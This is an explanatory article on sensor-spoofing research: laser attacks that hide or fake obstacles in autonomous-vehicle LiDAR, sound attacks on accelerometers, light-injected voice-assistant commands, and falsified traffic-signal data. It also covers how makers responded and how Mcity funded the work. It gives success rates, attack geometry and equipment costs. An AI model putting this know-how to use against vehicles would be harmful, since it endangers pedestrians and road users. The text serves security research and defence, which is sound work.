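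The researchers then simulated Apollo driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. When the attack began 10 metres from the car, Apollo crashed in at most one of ten runs. When it began at 18 metres or more, Apollo crashed in all ten with either of the two older Velodyne sensors or the Helios, which uses random timing. Apollo never crashed with the XT32, which uses fingerprinting.

That protection did not last long. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, reasoned that a LiDAR must accept a small error in the gap between pulses. If it tolerates an error of T_α and the attacker's pulses are T_A apart, the share of measurements in which it accepts a false pair is

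min(1, T_α / T_A)

With a tolerance of 50 nanoseconds and a pulse every 1,000 nanoseconds, the chance that some pair of pulses fits the fingerprint is 5%. If the pulses are less than 50 nanoseconds apart, some pair always fits. Firing that fast overheats the laser and weakens its pulses, so the researchers did it only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. An attacker must know roughly how the LiDAR scans, but doesn't have to predict individual pulses. Within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, the attack removed 96% of the XT32's points and all of the points from the Hesai AT128, which also uses fingerprinting. Outdoors, it hid a car 12 metres from an XT32 with a success rate of 98% over 15 seconds.

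### A moving car and a pedestrian

Before 2025, researchers had attacked only slow targets. In the comparison by Sato and colleagues, a 2021 tracking system by Cao, Fu, Mao and others followed a target moving at 0.4 km/h from 4 metres away, and the 2022 removal attack reached a speed of 5 km/h and a distance of 10 metres. Both systems used an ordinary camera to find the LiDAR. In the new tests, this method already failed at 10 metres because the sensor looked too small.

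The 2025 team's device instead detected the infrared light that a LiDAR must emit to work. An aiming error of 1 degree misses by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres, so the team also used a much wider beam than before.

The researchers rented a private road and drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a person standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. The laser was at the roadside, 10 metres from the person, and started firing when the car was about 110 metres away. They made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. The table shows how often the detector missed the person at 60 km/h, assuming that a "successful" attack means a missed detection. The figures without an attack follow from the detection rates they report.

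| Distance to the person | Livox Horizon, attack | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

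The attack on the Horizon, which has random timing but no fingerprinting, hid the person until the car was about 20 metres away, which is the braking distance from 60 km/h. Even a one-second delay before braking would add about 17 metres, so a car relying on this detector would probably not have stopped in time. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective.

The AT128 result is convincing only beyond about 30 metres. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the person as often without the attack as with it, and in the last 10 metres it missed the person more often without the attack. The laser sometimes failed to fire because its receiver had not picked up the LiDAR's light. The detector's poor performance on clean data also makes it hard to tell how much the attack contributed.

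The team could also create a phantom wall with the vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, but only on the older VLP-32c, whose timing is predictable. At 20 to 30 metres from the wall, the LiDAR recorded about 1,000 false points on average.

A person drove the car in all these high-speed tests, so they measure only what the LiDAR and the detector missed. To test how a self-driving car would react, the researchers used a small development vehicle controlled by the open-source system Autoware. It normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable model of an SUV, but under attack it drove into the model at 5 km/h. In another test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h when a phantom wall made it stop, and it didn't move again until the attack ended.

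According to the researchers, these were the first LiDAR spoofing attacks on a vehicle that driving software was controlling. They do not say how often they repeated the attacks. The vehicle used a VLP-32c LiDAR and found obstacles with a conventional clustering program instead of a neural network. The tests took place at night. No experiment in either study combined high speed, a newer LiDAR and a car that drove itself.

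### Recovering the hidden scene

In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), researchers from Keio and Sony Semiconductor Solutions showed that high-frequency pulses still worked against a production-ready LiDAR. Without a defence, three detectors found almost no vehicles in the affected area.

The defence relies on the LiDAR taking several measurements at once, as many newer models do. This sensor takes 96. The attacker's beam is wide enough to reach all the receivers, so each records the same pattern of false pulses. Real echoes differ between receivers because each laser beam hits something different. Subtracting the average signal left too many false pulses, so the team trained a neural network to remove them. The strongest remaining pulse then gives the true distance.

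With this defence, the best detector found 92% of the hidden vehicles when the LiDAR was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h, even though the network had learned only from simulated attacks. It processed about 32 scans a second, which is fast enough for driving, but it ran on a high-end graphics card. It also needs the full record of received light, which LiDARs usually discard.

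Detecting the attack is easier than undoing it. Sato and colleagues expect software to recognise the random scatter of points, and suggest that the car then slow down. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) extended the high-speed work to detection.

These defences do not cover every attack on LiDAR, such as the electromagnetic interference that researchers at Zhejiang used, according to Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025* (2025). *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents the first practical laser attack on a self-driving vehicle's estimate of its own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* extends the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where earlier attempts often failed because there were many landmarks.

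### Robotaxis and their private software

Waymo's robotaxis use LiDARs that are not for sale, so Sato and colleagues could not test them. Their 2023 study also left out sensors that work at 1,550 nanometres, such as Luminar's. They acknowledge that robotaxis may have countermeasures. Their results make an attack on a robotaxi plausible but do not show how often it would succeed.

Other sensors might reveal a hidden pedestrian. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, called the combination of LiDAR and radar "an additional safety net" (Fortune, 2025), but he was discussing safety in general, not spoofing. After the 2019 attack, Paul Newman of the British software company Oxbotica told Communications of the ACM that an attacker would have to fake consistent data in two of three kinds of sensor. Whether this is necessary depends on how the software combines the sensors' data. Zhang and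 colleagues list conditions for a collision with a hidden object that include an uninterrupted attack and LiDAR that dominates the other sensors.

Sato and colleagues think sensor fusion is far from a sufficient defense because self-driving cars depend so heavily on LiDAR. They cite their own test vehicle, but the only obstacle detection they describe on it used LiDAR. They also argue that several LiDARs would offer little extra protection. An attacker could use several lasers, and only one LiDAR probably covers each area, because LiDARs that scan the same area interfere with one another. They did not test either claim.

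Camera research gives another reason not to assume that commercial software behaves like open-source software. A summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, describes tests of published attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but the results did not carry over to other systems. One reason was that commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected, so hiding a sign briefly may not be enough.

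Driving software is also changing. These LiDAR studies tested detection on programs that list the objects around the car. A model trained end to end turns sensor data into driving decisions without necessarily producing such a list, so the studies' success rates do not directly apply to it. An end-to-end model that uses LiDAR would still have to drive without the points that a laser had erased. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, so attacks on LiDAR do not affect them.

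### Why not throw a rock?

After Petit and colleagues announced the first LiDAR attack in 2015, Brad Templeton (2015), in *Tricking LIDARS and robocars*, called it real but not very frightening. The attacker has to be near the car, can affect only a few cars at a time and may get caught. Throwing a ball onto the road can also make a self-driving car brake unnecessarily. Templeton was more worried about hackers who could take over many cars remotely and anonymously.

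People have already interfered with robotaxis by much simpler means than attacking their sensors. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, vandals burned several Waymo cars and the company stopped its service downtown, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that a prankster in San Francisco had arranged for 50 Waymo cars to be ordered to the same street. The prank disrupted far more cars at once than a laser could.

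Cao, Wang and colleagues, who designed a traffic cone that cameras and LiDARs miss, distinguish it from rocks and nails. Rocks and nails also endanger cars with human drivers, so a crash they cause may not be the fault of self-driving technology. A person would notice the altered cone that the software misses, and the researchers see finding and fixing such faults as their job in computer security. This is a good reason to study the attacks, but it does not make them more likely.

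The objection is strongest for phantom objects, since throwing a ball in front of a car has much the same effect. It is weaker for attacks that hide a pedestrian, which a ball cannot do. Templeton expected software to recognise a flood of random pulses as noise and stop the car safely, in which case high-frequency removal would be just another way to stop a car. Autoware did not do this in the 2025 test and drove into the inflatable SUV.

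Attacking a vehicle with a rock costs nothing and takes no expertise. The 2025 laser system cost about $13,700, including laboratory equipment and a laptop, though the researchers say a cheaper signal generator would save more than $6,000. Building and adjusting the laser system also took specialist skill.

The laser might be harder to trace than a rock, since its beam is invisible and leaves nothing at the scene. But the device has to be within sight of the car, whose cameras may film it. The false points also appear in the attacker's direction, so saved LiDAR data could help investigators work out where the beam came from.

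An attacker can also use a laser on one passing car after another, as long as their sensors are vulnerable to the same pulses. Sato and colleagues think someone might use the attack to damage the reputation of self-driving services, because it exploits the technology itself. Someone who only wants to cause a crash has easier options, such as rocks. Unlike with rocks, manufacturers can make the laser attack harder by changing the LiDAR or its software.

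## Who was told about the flaws, and what changed?

Security researchers usually report flaws, such as a sensor's vulnerability to sound or laser light, through coordinated disclosure. They tell the affected companies privately and agree with them on a publication date. If the flaw is in software, the company uses that time to write a patch, which customers install when the flaw becomes public.

This works less well for a flaw in the physics of a sensor. A software update cannot stiffen the springs in an accelerometer or put a light barrier inside a microphone. Chipmakers also sell the same part to many companies and may not know every product that contains it. An improved chip design would help future phones, but phones already sold keep the old chip.

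Researchers who waited for a complete fix might have to wait until people had thrown away the last vulnerable device. Publishing earlier can give attackers ideas, but it also reaches the engineers who choose sensors for new products, and there are too many of them to contact privately. Telling companies before publication is still useful, because they can check the finding, write advice for customers and change any software that makes the attack more harmful.

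A company can respond by confirming a flaw, giving advice or changing a product. Only repeating the attack on the changed product can show whether the problem is solved.

### The accelerometer alert of 2017

The researchers behind the WALNUT attack alerted all five chipmakers whose accelerometers they had tested, according to Dark Reading's *Sound Waves Used to Hack Common Data Sensors*. They did so before publication, according to Tech Design Forums' *Motion sensors get earache*. They also told ICS-CERT, a US government team that dealt with security flaws in industrial control systems, and it published an alert on 14 March 2017.

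CISA's updated alert, *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017), lists 20 accelerometer models that might be affected. These are all the models the researchers tested, including the three Murata sensors that showed no effect. The table gives each maker's response as the alert records it.

| Maker | Models listed | Confirmed the flaws | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog Devices | 6 | Yes | Advisory on mounting, damping and filtering |
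| STMicroelectronics | 5 | Yes | – |
| Murata | 5 | Not recorded | – |
| InvenSense | 3 | Yes | Statement on newer sensors and device design |
| Bosch | 1 | Yes | Advisory and mounting instructions |

Murata was not among the makers that confirmed the flaws. This fits the test results, in which its other two sensors reacted only slightly. It is unclear from the alert whether Murata disputed the findings or had not finished checking them.

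InvenSense came closest to announcing a product change. It said that successive generations of its sensors had become less sensitive to vibration, and that device designers should choose suitable sensors and deal with sound attacks in their own designs. But it gave no figures, and because the improvement spanned several generations, it probably began before the researchers reported the attack. Tech Design Forums writes that Bosch and other makers provided updates on "mitigation strategies and implementation changes". That could refer to changes in the chips or in how customers should install them.

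ICS-CERT was still working with the makers to find out which products contained the chips and what each maker planned to do. The update added a link to Analog Devices' advisory but no list of products, so the owner of a phone or drone could not tell from the alert whether the device contained one of the 20 chip models.

People disagreed about how much this mattered. Mike Murray of the security company Lookout told Dark Reading that the attack was academic and posed no real-world risk, because devices do not usually use accelerometer data for anything dangerous. That is true of a step counter, but accelerometer data also helps determine when a car's airbag fires. CISA lists healthcare and transport among the sectors that use these sensors, and notes that an attacker would probably have to be close to the device and that the harm depends on how the device uses the data. In the worst case, the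 attacker could gain some control over a device that acts mainly on unchecked sensor data.

### Advice on mounting the chip

Analog Devices replied with a three-page advisory that dealt mainly with the circuit board under the chip. The company said sound makes the board vibrate, which shakes the accelerometer. The board bends between its mounting points, and the largest deflection grows roughly with the fourth power of the distance between them, so halving that distance would reduce the deflection to about a sixteenth.

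The advisory describes the board's acceleration as

a = Q d ω² sin(ωt)

where d is how far the sound bends the board and ω is 2π times the sound's frequency. Q is the factor by which the board amplifies the vibration at its own resonant frequency. Because ω is squared, tiny movements matter at high frequencies. A board that moves 30 nanometres either way at 2,900 Hz reaches an acceleration of about 1 g.

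If the board and the accelerometer resonate at the same frequency, the board amplifies the sound's effect and the accelerometer amplifies it again. Analog Devices therefore advises customers to make the board resonate at a higher frequency than the accelerometer. A thicker board or closer mounting points can achieve this and also reduce bending.

A phone needs further precautions because its speaker is on the same board as the accelerometer. Analog Devices recommends placing the accelerometer far from the speaker and adding mounting points close to the accelerometer. It also recommends placing the speaker near an outer mounting point, so that its vibrations pass into the phone's case. Trenches cut through the board can isolate both parts. The advisory lists nine methods in all, including damping materials and better filtering.

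Analog Devices also suggested that the researchers' results might be partly due to the size of their test board and the way they had mounted it. The original experiments partly support this, because the same model of accelerometer gave much larger false readings in one Samsung phone than in another. Analog Devices said the more vulnerable phone's mounting or housing may also have been less than ideal. But that phone was a finished product, so this explanation implies that an ordinary customer can buy a device with this weakness.

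The company's account of the electronics is less convincing. It says its products already have filters that effectively reduce the effect of such vibrations, yet one of its automotive chips had given false readings in the Michigan tests. It also expects a sensor shaken beyond its range to produce an out-of-range reading that the rest of the system can detect, but in an output control attack the false reading can be well within the normal range.

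The advisory includes no measurements of a board before and after these changes. The advice is physically sound, and designers can apply it to new products, but it leaves most of the work to the companies that buy the chips and does not help devices already in use.

### An invention for licence

The Michigan researchers' defence changes the timing of the software's sensor readings, so an update could add it to some devices already in use. The University of Michigan offers the method to companies as technology number 7092 in its catalogue of available inventions. The listing names Kevin Fu, Ofir Weisse, Peter Honeyman and Timothy Trippel as the inventors, and gives drones, cars, industrial machines and medical devices as possible uses. It does not name a licensee or show that any product uses the method.

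The university describes existing filters and shielding as inadequate, while Analog Devices expects reliable operation if customers manage mounting and filtering properly, and both have a commercial interest in the matter. The sampling method does not stop output control attacks, so a manufacturer designing a new product would do better to fix the amplifier and the filter, and use the sampling method only for products whose hardware it can no longer change.

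### Eight companies and an agreed date

Sugawara and colleagues told eight companies about their findings on the laser attack against voice assistants. Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook ran the assistants or made devices that used them. August makes smart locks, and Ford and Tesla make cars that owners could link to a voice assistant. The researchers describe the other company, Analog Devices, as a major supplier of MEMS microphones.

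The researchers stayed in contact with the companies' security teams, with ICS-CERT and with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Everyone agreed on a publication date of 4 November 2019.

In their first public responses, Google, Apple, Amazon, Tesla and Ford neither disputed the attack nor confirmed that their products were vulnerable. Google said it was reviewing the research closely, Apple declined to comment and Amazon did not reply in time, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers used a laser to hack Alexa and other voice assistants* (2019), a reprint of a CNN story. Amazon told WIRED that it was reviewing the paper, according to Android Central's *Hackers can control your Google Home or Amazon Echo*. The Independent's *Alexa, Google Home and Siri can be hacked with lasers, researchers find*, reprinted from The New York Times,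 reported that all five companies said they were studying the findings.

The researchers told CNN that a true fix would require redesigning the microphones. Until then, owners could keep their speakers out of sight of the windows and watch for a spot of light on the device or a spoken reply to a command nobody had given. On their website, Sugawara and colleagues wrote that they had seen no sign of anyone using the attack maliciously. CNN put the cost of the equipment at less than $400, so many people could have afforded to try the attack once the paper was public.

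Sara Rampazzi, one of the researchers, told Kelly Jackson Higgins of Dark Reading in 2020 that Amazon had made slight updates to Alexa's software. One update stopped attackers from finding a PIN by trying one code after another. This may be the limit of three wrong attempts that the team describes in its paper. The change reduces what an attacker can do with a laser, but the microphone still responds to light, and commands that need no PIN are unaffected.

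Rampazzi also said that newer devices had a cover over the microphone, which made it harder to find and to reach with a laser. The researchers did not know whether Amazon or anyone else had added the cover because of their work. Manufacturers cover microphones for other reasons, such as keeping out dust.

In slides for Black Hat Europe, a security conference, in December 2020, Sugawara and colleagues listed the companies' changes: better recognition of individual users, limits on guessing PINs, and stronger checks on who may give a command, including a second proof of identity. On the next slide, headed "Still vulnerable!", they wrote that some connected devices still carried out commands without any security check, and that an attacker could still control the assistant and everything linked to it by reaching only one microphone.

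Rampazzi and Benjamin Cyr planned to demonstrate this on a third-generation Amazon Echo, which had not been available for the original tests. They had not yet tested the fourth generation. They also planned to manipulate a security camera by giving commands to the assistant that controlled it.

The 2024 attacks by Shi and colleagues worked on every model they tested, so manufacturers had not removed the flaw from those products.

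### Thirty-one companies and a traffic cone

A company that took seriously a warning about the traffic cone that both a camera and a LiDAR fail to detect could still have no complete patch to install. The cone exploits errors in neural networks, and Cao, Wang and colleagues write that preventing the attack completely would mean eliminating the networks' vulnerability to such inputs, which nobody knows how to do. The company can replace the networks with a software update, and in that respect the problem should be easier to deal with than a flaw in a microphone.

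The researchers told 31 companies developing or testing self-driving vehicles about the attack. By 18 May 2021, 19 of them (61%) had replied. Most were still investigating whether the attack affected them and how badly, and some had met with the researchers to help with this.

In *Poster*, a conference summary of the same research, Cao, Wang and colleagues report that 18 companies (58%) had replied and begun to investigate by 14 January 2022. This is lower than the earlier count. The number of companies that have replied cannot fall, so either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers counted differently the second time. Either way, 12 or 13 companies had not replied after almost eight months.

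The researchers did not publish the companies' names or individual answers, so outsiders cannot tell which companies found no problem, which found one and fixed it, and which stopped looking.

Cao, Wang and colleagues argue that driving software should not depend on automatic emergency braking, a separate backup system that brakes when a crash is imminent. They accept that it could make some crashes less severe, but they cite a report by AAA, the American motoring association, of a 60% failure rate in popular cars. Even a successful emergency stop can cause a collision with the car behind.

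### Baidu, Velodyne and the traffic lights

Less is public about who was told of the attacks that added false cars to LiDAR data. Baidu, which develops Apollo, and Velodyne, which made the LiDAR used in the laboratory tests, had an obvious interest in them. On the website for the 2019 attack, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*, the researchers do not mention contacting either company. On the website for the 2020 attack, *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception*, they answer seven questions about the research, none of them about disclosure. The researchers may well have told both companies without announcing it.

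Baidu had at least one direct connection to this research by 2021, because Jin Fang of Baidu Research co-wrote the traffic cone paper. That paper concerns a different attack, and it is not public whether Baidu was among the 31 companies.

Baidu has since replaced the neural network that the researchers fooled in 2019, and some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, but neither change was clearly a response to the attacks. A LiDAR maker could also narrow the angle from which its sensor accepts light, but this would reduce the sensor's range and sensitivity.

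The traffic-light system I-SIG runs on roadside computers, so its operators could in principle patch it at every intersection. Chen and colleagues discussed with its developers why it planned only two stages ahead, the design choice that the late-car attack exploits. That discussion does not show what the Department of Transportation, which sponsored the system, knew about the attack or did in response.

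Tampa later used roadside cameras and radar to measure queues, but this was not necessarily a response to the attack either, because the city's shortage of equipped cars would have been reason enough.

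## What did Michigan's car industry contribute, and where have the researchers gone?

Bosch and Ford, two of the companies that had to respond to these attacks, were also paying for vehicle research at the University of Michigan. Bosch made one of the accelerometers covered by the 2017 government alert, and Ford offered a voice service that let an attacker guess PINs without limit. Both were early members of Mcity, the university's centre for connected and automated vehicles, which helped fund at least five of the Michigan security studies.

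### A small town for test cars

Mcity's test track opened in Ann Arbor on 20 July 2015. Mcity (2015) described it as the first controlled environment in the world designed specifically for testing connected and automated vehicles. It covers 32 acres (13 hectares) and has junctions, traffic lights, pavements and imitation building fronts. The designers included faded lane markings and road signs with graffiti. Engineers can repeat a difficult situation there as often as they like before taking a car onto a public street.

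The university and Michigan's transport department paid for the track, which cost about $10 million. Companies paid separately for membership. Fifteen lead members were investing $1 million each over three years, and 33 affiliates $150,000 each, a total of nearly $20 million. The lead members included Ford, General Motors, Honda, Nissan and Toyota, and the parts makers Bosch, Delphi and Denso. The insurer State Farm, the phone company Verizon and the traffic-signal company Econolite also joined.

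Any organisation could use the track, but members and university researchers had priority. According to The Truth About Cars' *Michigan to Stay Ahead of Silicon Valley With "Mcity"* (2015), companies that contributed enough also got access to all the research done there, whoever sponsored it. The article added that a generation earlier, American car executives avoided playing golf together because they feared an antitrust investigation.

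The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), which dates from 1965, is known for its work on road safety. In 2012 it launched a trial with nearly 3,000 connected vehicles. Mcity's parent organisation planned to expand the trial to 9,000 vehicles around Ann Arbor. It also planned to have a shared network of connected and automated vehicles, some of them driverless, in the city by 2021.

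Two of the five researchers behind the 2018 traffic-light attack, Yiheng Feng and Henry Liu, held posts at UMTRI, according to *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*. The attack used the same general kind of radio message as the trial, but the experiments used only simulated cars.

### Fewer members and more federal money

Mcity's membership fell from 68 between 2015 and 2018 to 52 in the next three years and 26 in the three after that, according to Liu's *Director's Letter*. In December 2024 it had 15 members.

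Membership has also become much cheaper. Under a scheme that began in July 2024, a company with revenue above $1 billion pays $50,000 a year and a small startup pays $5,000, according to Mcity's *For Industry*. At those prices, 15 members would bring in at most $750,000 a year in cash, compared with more than $6 million a year in 2015. (Members can also pay in kind, at twice the cash price.)

Government grants have more than made up the difference. Over ten years, Mcity put more than $25 million of membership fees into research at the university. According to Liu, it attracted more than $50 million in federal research funding in three years. So companies probably matter less to Mcity's finances now than they did between 2018 and 2020, when the five security studies appeared.

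In March 2025 Mcity became part of UMTRI, and Liu now directs both. Mcity still rents out its track, and it also offers a downloadable digital copy of the track and a "data engine" for developing AI models from vehicle data. In October 2026 Mcity announced its newest member, blueflite, which won a state grant for a project on autonomous organ transport.

Researchers elsewhere can also run tests on the track over the internet. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid $5.1 million for this, according to Mcity's *Remote Access Funded by NSF*. The service opened in October 2024. In Michigan Engineering's *Mcity opens for remote testing of autonomous vehicle technologies* (2024), Liu said it would be especially valuable to universities that lack the resources of a large public institution.

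The system can combine a real car on the track with simulated traffic, which UMTRI's *Simulation* calls mixed-reality testing. The simulator in the 2019 LiDAR study had no vehicle physics, but a mixed-reality test could send a phantom obstacle to a real car's software and measure the braking. The test would not show whether a roadside laser could produce the phantom, because simulated objects reach the software as data, not light.

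### What Mcity paid for

The table lists the support the researchers acknowledged in their papers. The first five studies received money from Mcity, and the last used its track.

| Study | Support from Mcity | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| One false car at a traffic light (2018) | Award | NSF, US Navy |
| False data along a road with several traffic lights (2018) | Financial support | None named |
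| Phantom obstacles in Apollo's LiDAR data (2019) | Award | NSF, US Navy |
| Replayed hidden cars, and two defences (2020) | Partial support | NSF |
| Laser commands to voice assistants (2020) | Award | NSF, US defence agencies and a Japanese research agency; gifts from Intel, AMD and Analog Devices |
| False data shared between vehicles (2023) | Use of the track | NSF, a transport research centre and a national AI institute |

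None of the papers says how much Mcity contributed. Federal agencies also paid for four of the five funded studies, so companies were not the only source of money for those four. The exception is the second traffic study, *Vulnerability of Traffic Control System Under Cyber-Attacks Using Falsified Data*, in which Feng and four colleagues thank only Mcity.

That study extended the traffic-light research from one intersection to a simulated stretch of Plymouth Road with six. The attacker could make the signal controller count too many or too few cars in a traffic movement. The worst attack on a single movement hid cars going straight ahead at the second intersection. The controller then always gave them the shortest permitted green light, and the queue grew back through the third, fourth and fifth intersections, where it also blocked cars turning from the side streets.

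An attacker with several movements to choose from has to find the worst combination. The search covered 20 movements, each with cars added or removed, which gives 40 attacks on one movement but

C(20, 4) × 2⁴ = 77,520

attacks on four at once. Feng and colleagues tried a shortcut that finds the worst single attack, keeps it, and then looks for the best one to add. This takes only 40 + 38 + 36 + 34 = 148 simulations. It found the same answer as the full search for one or two movements and came very close for three or four. The same method could help a city decide which intersections to protect first. Not every attack did harm, and at a made-up test intersection some of them even reduced the total delay.

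For the 2023 study of vehicles that share sensor data, the researchers used the track to stage right turns and lane merges and recorded data from three cars at once. Staging near-collisions on a public road would have been dangerous, and a single car could not have supplied the data.

The LiDAR researchers had more trouble moving their tests from the laboratory to the road. After the 2019 attack, Yulong Cao told Communications of the ACM that the team was working with the test facility on defences, and the planned track tests were to be part of this work. The magazine named GM, Honda and Ford among the facility's sponsors. But in the 2020 follow-up study, which also had Mcity funding, the researchers still fired the laser only in the laboratory. They wrote that aiming accurately at the LiDAR on a real vehicle was hard without road tests and precision instruments, and they left real-world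 testing for later. Having a track nearby evidently did not solve the problem. Researchers from Irvine and Keio ran the first LiDAR spoofing tests at 60 km/h in 2025, on a private road they had rented.

### Ranking attackers as well as attacks

Mcity also published its own security research. *Cybersecurity in self-driving cars* (2018) introduced the Mcity Threat Identification Model, a method for comparing threats. The model covers who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, which part of the vehicle is vulnerable, how the attack works, and how it would harm the victim's safety, privacy or finances.

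Older methods, from the US road safety agency and a European project called EVITA, did not account for the specific people behind an attack and their motives, according to Robotics 24/7's *Mcity Model IDs Connected Car Security Risks*. One quantity in the new model is

attack potential = attacker's ability − system's ability to withstand the attack

so the same car can be safe from a vandal but not from an expert. The potential can also rise with no change to the car, for instance when better lasers become cheap.

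The researchers tried the model on automated parking. They gave the highest likelihood, six on a ten-point scale, to two attacks. In one, a mechanic disables the car's range sensors to create more repair work. In the other, an expert sends a false signal that turns off remote parking. They gave the highest impact, seven, to an attack in which a thief imitates the remote-parking signal to steal the car.

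The researchers based these scores on judgement rather than counts of real attacks. The mechanic is still a useful example, because experiments with lasers and loudspeakers tend to leave out people who already have physical access to the car. Those experiments test whether an attack can work but provide little evidence about who would attempt one. The 2018 traffic-light team suggested a motive, blocking the roads to a competitor's business, but had no evidence that anyone had tried it.

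Andre Weimerskirch, the threat model's lead author, ran Mcity's cybersecurity working group and was also vice president of cybersecurity at Lear, a car parts supplier. Chen and colleagues thanked him for feedback on the traffic-light paper and cited an earlier paper on the threat model for its list of ways to falsify a vehicle's data.

### Did the sponsors shape the research?

In the study of the laser attack on voice assistants, which offers the clearest evidence on this point, sponsors do not appear to have suppressed bad news. Mcity helped pay for the study while Ford was one of Mcity's sponsors, yet the researchers reported that Ford's voice service did not limit PIN guesses. Analog Devices, a major supplier of the type of microphone under attack, had also given the researchers money. They disclosed the gift, warned the company and published the result.

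Companies' influence on which projects get started would be harder to detect, because a rejected proposal does not produce a paper. Mcity openly offers member companies some say. Under its 2026 terms, members can "help drive strategy for applied research" as partners on large grant proposals, and can get matching funds for projects they direct if these fit Mcity's interests. Those terms don't establish how Mcity chose security projects in 2018.

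The main LiDAR attacks were on software from Baidu and sensors from Velodyne, neither of which was among the 15 lead members in 2015. No study in the table tested the self-driving software of Ford, GM or Toyota. Availability explains this more simply than favoritism toward members does. The code for Baidu's Apollo software was public, as was the code for the traffic lights, and anyone could buy a Velodyne sensor. Researchers in Irvine and Japan, who had no membership scheme, used much the same targets.

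The partnership gave Michigan's researchers money, a track, and comments from at least one industry engineer. These papers show no sign that the researchers ever got access to a member's driving software. Such access would have let them answer one of the biggest open questions about the attacks.

Mcity's purpose may have had more effect on how people there talked about the work. Huei Peng, its director in 2018, said that a mass market for automated vehicles would not develop without "robust, fool-proof cybersecurity", and that Mcity funded such research to remove barriers to their widespread use. This view treats a security flaw as an obstacle to a goal that everyone already shares. However, Kevin Fu made a similar argument after moving to Northeastern, so the view evidently does not depend on Mcity funding. Fu told Northeastern University that if new technologies cannot tolerate such attacks,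 consumers will lose confidence and the technologies could go unused for decades.

### Later work by the Michigan researchers

At Northeastern, Fu has continued to study how sensors respond to signals they were not designed for. One project extends this research from false readings to eavesdropping by recovering sound from still pictures. It exploits the camera's optical stabiliser, as did the *Poltergeist* attack, which used sound to change the picture. Fu also still works with Wenyuan Xu in Zhejiang, most recently on the 2026 review of electromagnetic attacks.

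Benjamin Cyr continued to study the laser attack on microphones. In the first study, the researchers could only suggest why a microphone responds to light. By 2025, Cyr, Fu and their colleagues had measured the effects of heat and electric current separately, which matters for designing a better cover.

Qi Alfred Chen's group at Irvine has done the most to test LiDAR spoofing outside the laboratory, with newer sensors and moving cars. Feng moved to Purdue and worked with Chen and Z. Morley Mao on the detector that checks cars' messages against roadside cameras. The detector gave traffic lights a source of information the attacker does not control, which the 2018 team had recommended but not built.

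Sara Rampazzi moved to the University of Florida and worked on the 2022 attack that erases pedestrians from LiDAR data. Takeshi Sugawara's university in Tokyo was also a partner, continuing the collaboration from the voice-assistant study. Cao led that research from Michigan and was at Nvidia by 2023, when *ADoPT*, the defence that looks for objects with no history in earlier scans, was published. Chaowei Xiao, another member of the 2019 LiDAR team, had moved to Nvidia and Arizona State by 2021, when the study on the traffic cone missed by both cameras and LiDARs was published.

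These researchers also review one another's work. Xiaoyu Ji and Wenyuan Xu of Zhejiang, who wrote *Poltergeist* with Fu, were the reviewers who guided the 2020 LiDAR paper through its final revisions (its "shepherds"). This is normal in a small specialty, but it means many of the people qualified to judge a result have worked with someone connected to it.

In 2019 Michigan's Mert Pesé, Kang Shin and colleagues presented LibreCAN, a tool that automatically works out the private message format on a car's internal network, according to Communications of the ACM. They estimated that an attacker with such a tool would need 40 minutes to prepare an attack on an unfamiliar car. This makes it more plausible that someone could alter a car's speed or position data before the radio signs it, as the traffic-light attack assumes. Pesé recommended a firewall that stops devices plugged into the car's diagnostic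 port from sending commands.

Research on false vehicle data continues at Michigan. Mao co-wrote the 2026 study in which shifting a car's reported position by half a metre caused needless braking. Michigan researchers also worked with Arizona on the attack that uses sound to turn a drone's camera. Liu, who helped show in 2018 that one car's false messages could jam an intersection, now leads the organisation installing vehicle radio equipment at 75 sites in Ann Arbor. That attack would matter there only if the city lets messages from cars set the timing of its traffic lights.
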